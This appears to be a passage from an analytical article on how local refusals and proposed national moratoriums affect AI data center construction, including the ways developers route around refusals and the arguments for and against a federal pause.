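The figures for Memphis and Mount Pleasant cover only computing hardware, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The list also isn't a random sample, since projects that fail early rarely become well known.

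Only the Virginia project has failed, and it failed because the county didn't advertise a hearing properly. County officials had approved the project and spent over $1.7 million defending it in court. The Saline Township board did refuse its project, but construction began within weeks of the settlement.

The country's other two largest AI sites, at New Carlisle and Abilene, are already operating. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to nearly double to 1,925 megawatts by 2028. In New Mexico, the state supreme court suspended a well for 25 days, but this has not changed the scale of Project Jupiter. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 the campus will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The projection for Colossus 2 is about 1.1 million.

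Delay matters more than these outcomes suggest. The sites that Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, so a 12-month moratorium would add about 30 to 100 percent to the construction time. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would more than triple during the moratorium. A company delayed this way could fall well behind its rivals, but the rivals would keep going, and the frontier of AI would advance at almost the same speed.

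### Ten candidate sites

It is hard to stop a developer one county at a time, because the developer needs only one approval. Suppose a company has ten candidate sites, and each local government refuses with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the company has an 89 percent chance of at least one approval. If each refuses with probability 0.9, that chance is still about 65 percent.

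Real refusal rates seem to be lower than this. Of the 898 projects in Miklian's construction comparison, developers had canceled 95 by October 2026 and started building 388. The other 415 were still only announced. Even if all of those failed, the failure rate would be 57 percent. But these projects may have had better odds than most, because developers often drop an unpromising site before announcing it.

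The result also depends on how many approvals the company needs. If it has ten candidate sites, each with a refusal probability of 0.8, and needs three campuses, its chance of getting them is 32 percent. Widespread refusals could therefore slow the industry's growth long before they prevented any one company from finding a site to train its next model.

A developer also has to pursue its candidate sites at the same time. At the same refusal rate, trying one site at a time would take five attempts on average. At a year each, the search would take longer than building the campus. Options on land are cheap compared with chips, so large developers can afford to hold several, but a smaller company may not manage ten applications at once.

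A statewide pause can block every site at once, so refusals can't be assumed to be independent. Suppose all ten sites are in one state, and there is a 30 percent chance that its governor halts the permits they need. Without a halt, each county still has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The probability that the developer gets no site rises from 11 percent to 38 percent.

The developer can reduce that risk by spreading its candidate sites over several states. If each state has an independent 30 percent chance of halting permits, the probability of total failure falls to 28 percent with five sites in each of two states, and to 22 percent with one site in each of ten states. The developer could still try other states if New York and Oregon both halted permits, but not under a national moratorium.

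County decisions aren't fully independent either, because officials copy each other's ordinances and opposition groups work across county lines. Miklian looked at counties in the three months after a neighbor with the same opposition group adopted a restriction. Five of the 54 monthly observations ended in a first restriction, compared with about one in 900 overall. Five cases are too few to show that one county's decision caused the next, and the adjusted estimate is compatible with no effect. But voters across the country seem to be moving in the same direction.

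### Ways around a refusal

The easiest response to a refusal is to build somewhere nearby, as Tract did in Arizona. A developer can also keep the site and change the project, as Project Blue's developer did when Tucson refused to supply water. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC BLOX withdrew a proposed 195,000-square-foot data center in November 2024 after objections to its noise and appearance. Three months later it proposed a 65,000-square-foot building on part of the same site that needed no rezoning, according to Data Center Watch. The objections did reduce the amount of computing on the site, at least for the time being.

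There is no systematic count of how often projects move. A company bargaining over a factory usually gains power by threatening to build elsewhere. Miklian points out that this threat doesn't work on residents who want the company to leave. When the company does leave, it applies to build in the next county.

A company can also put new chips into a building it already has. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta repurposed it for frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt. It was then expected to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. By late November its computing hardware could draw 676 megawatts, making it the fourth-largest AI site in the world known to Epoch AI.

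Existing buildings are already zoned, and replacing their chips usually requires no new hearing. If the new chips do twice as much computing per watt, the owner can double the site's computing capacity without asking the utility for more power. But old buildings may need stronger floors or liquid cooling, and growth beyond the existing power supply requires the usual permits again, as Meta's gas plants in New Albany did.

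A company without its own data center can rent capacity in someone else's. Anthropic uses Amazon's site at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI also lists it as a user of Colossus 2, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. So a county that turns Anthropic away doesn't keep it from training on a campus that went ahead elsewhere despite local opposition.

Companies can also spread one training run over several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. At regular intervals, the sites exchange and average the changes they have calculated, then continue from the same updated model. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers at once. That November, Microsoft said it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so they could work on the same training jobs.

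The network between sites has to carry a large but feasible amount of data. If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each change takes two bytes, one exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link of 10 terabits per second would send that in 1.6 seconds. If the sites exchange changes every 20 seconds, this adds a delay of at most about 8 percent of the time, and engineers can avoid much of that delay by calculating and sending simultaneously.

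Splitting a training run across several sites makes each site smaller, so each is easier to power and more likely to stay under a moratorium's size threshold. But the company then needs several approvals instead of one. If it has ten candidate sites and each has an 80 percent chance of refusal, its chance of winning at least four approvals is 12 percent. If the chance of refusal is 50 percent for the smaller sites, that rises to 83 percent. Distributed training therefore helps a company get around local refusals only if smaller campuses meet much less resistance. It is more useful for linking sites that already have permits.

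A training facility built abroad is outside the jurisdiction of American counties and utility commissions. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project inside a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for five gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. But such projects depend on the US federal government, which controls exports of advanced AI chips and can refuse to license them for a particular country.

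Data centers also face local opposition outside the United States. Denmark has paused new grid connections for them, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026), and TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch now tracks campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. But most of the evidence so far is of companies finding other sites inside the United States. Hyperion, one of the largest future sites in Epoch AI's projections, should have more than three times Colossus 2's projected computing power by January 2028.

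### Permits rarely single out training

Epoch AI notes that companies use the same buildings to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Permits rarely distinguish between these uses. When officials reject a campus, they reduce the computing power available for all three uses, and the company decides which to cut.

Suppose a company wants 3 gigawatts, one for training and two for answering users, and refusals leave it with 2.5. It can keep the full gigawatt for training and slow its service, raise prices or limit customers' usage. It might cut training instead if it needed revenue quickly. But a company that believes its survival depends on having the best model will probably protect the training run. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already lacked the computing power to meet demand in May 2026.

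A refusal could also block a data center that has nothing to do with frontier AI. Most projects that developers canceled in 2025 were too small for a frontier training run, and some may have been for cloud storage or business software. People who use these tools to slow the most powerful models therefore affect many other kinds of computing, and may affect frontier training last.

### The argument over a national moratorium

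Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide pause on building data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Their bill would also cover facilities that companies use to develop or operate AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress "passes comprehensive AI legislation", according to the bill as quoted in Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

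The bill targets buildings, whereas the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would restrict AI development itself. Even so, the bill's stated purpose is to protect the public "from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to GlobeSt (2026). Sanders has linked it to catastrophic risk, job losses and the concentration of political power.

Supporters of a national pause have a good answer to the problem of relocation. A developer refused in New York can now go to Texas, but under a pause it could not start a large AI campus in either state. Construction sites are also easy to see, so the government could enforce the pause without inspecting anyone's software. And the industry would have a reason to accept AI legislation, because it could not resume building until Congress passed some.

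They can also point to public support. Miklian counted 42 local ballot questions on data centers in November 2026, and voters took the restrictive side on every one, with a median vote of 77 percent. Ballotpedia's slightly different list had one exception. Of the 38 places Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential vote, 29 had voted Republican.

Adam McKay, the filmmaker, and Philip Eubanks, who runs the Climate Emergency Fund, argue that communities are winning local fights against data centers and that donors should pay for more of them. The fund has put half its money into groups campaigning in these fights, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*. Residents do win many individual fights, but the $200 billion figure comes from Data Center Watch's quarterly totals and has the same problems.

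Some of the people most worried about advanced AI oppose a construction moratorium, arguing that it would do little to slow frontier AI development. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would spend their money on better algorithms or prepare power supplies for when the pause ended. On this view, even a year-long freeze might delay the most capable models by only a few months.

The strength of that argument depends on whether the pause would stop campuses already under construction. Hyperion, Mount Pleasant and the expansion at New Carlisle would together add several gigawatts by about 2028. If the pause let them finish, the largest training runs could keep growing for a year or two before companies felt much effect. If it stopped them too, the effect would come quickly, but Congress would be halting projects on which companies had already spent billions, and the owners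 would probably demand compensation.

These critics also worry that if algorithms improve during a pause and companies then add a large amount of computing power at once, AI might advance suddenly, leaving less time to notice problems. Lagging companies and countries could catch up during the pause, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A moratorium in the United States alone would not bind China. Many of these critics would prefer a treaty against superintelligent AI, with international inspection of data centers.

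A supporter can reply that the danger of a sudden jump depends on how long the pause lasts and how people use the time. A year of serious safety research and new legislation could be worth faster development afterward, though this argument is weaker if Congress spends the year arguing. Because the bill sets no end date, its effect on safety would depend mostly on a second law whose contents nobody yet knows.

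The last objection is that Republicans might reject later laws aimed at dangerous models if the public connects AI safety with disputed claims about water use and with the left wing of the Democratic Party. But data centers have not divided voters along party lines so far. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has supported a moratorium in her state, according to Brookings, and most of the places that voted for limits in November were Republican. The national bill could still become partisan because of who sponsors it.

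The two sides also disagree about what opponents of data centers want. In 2025 Data Center Watch found that local concerns such as electricity bills, water and noise motivated most opponents. Its lead analyst, Miquel Vila, later told Fortune (2026) that people with no data center nearby were joining in. "What they oppose is AI," he said. If most opponents care about bills and water, a developer can win them over by paying for its own power and using dry cooling, and frontier training will continue on better terms for the neighbors. Those concessions won't satisfy people who oppose AI itself.

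A Brookings commentary accepts that a moratorium can give a community time to negotiate, but argues that pauses do little unless officials use them to collect data and make developers disclose more. It recommends public reporting, community benefit agreements and stronger protection for electricity customers, and says legislators should "resist the impulse to stop technology". This is sensible advice for someone who wants quieter data centers that pay their own costs. It doesn't address the worry that the models themselves are dangerous, because a campus could meet all these conditions and still train a dangerous model.

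The industry argues that demand is real and that construction brings jobs, tax revenue and an advantage over China. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a $100 billion data center project in Utah, has claimed that opposition groups receive money from Chinese entities. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that experts say there is little evidence of this, and the Brookings commentary describes the public's concerns as genuine.

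Congress has shown little interest in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill so far, but that may be changing. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium. In November, some of the Democrats who will lead the House from January urged one too, according to Planetizen. Trump could still veto a moratorium if Congress passed one.

Companies are meanwhile spending as if they will find the sites they need. According to Lichtenberg, they see a local refusal as "a routing problem, not a stop sign". But the three largest cloud companies have committed to $379 billion in leases that have not begun, and these contracts are based on particular buildings being ready on particular dates. A company that sends its chips to another county can still lose a great deal of money on the building it had planned to use.
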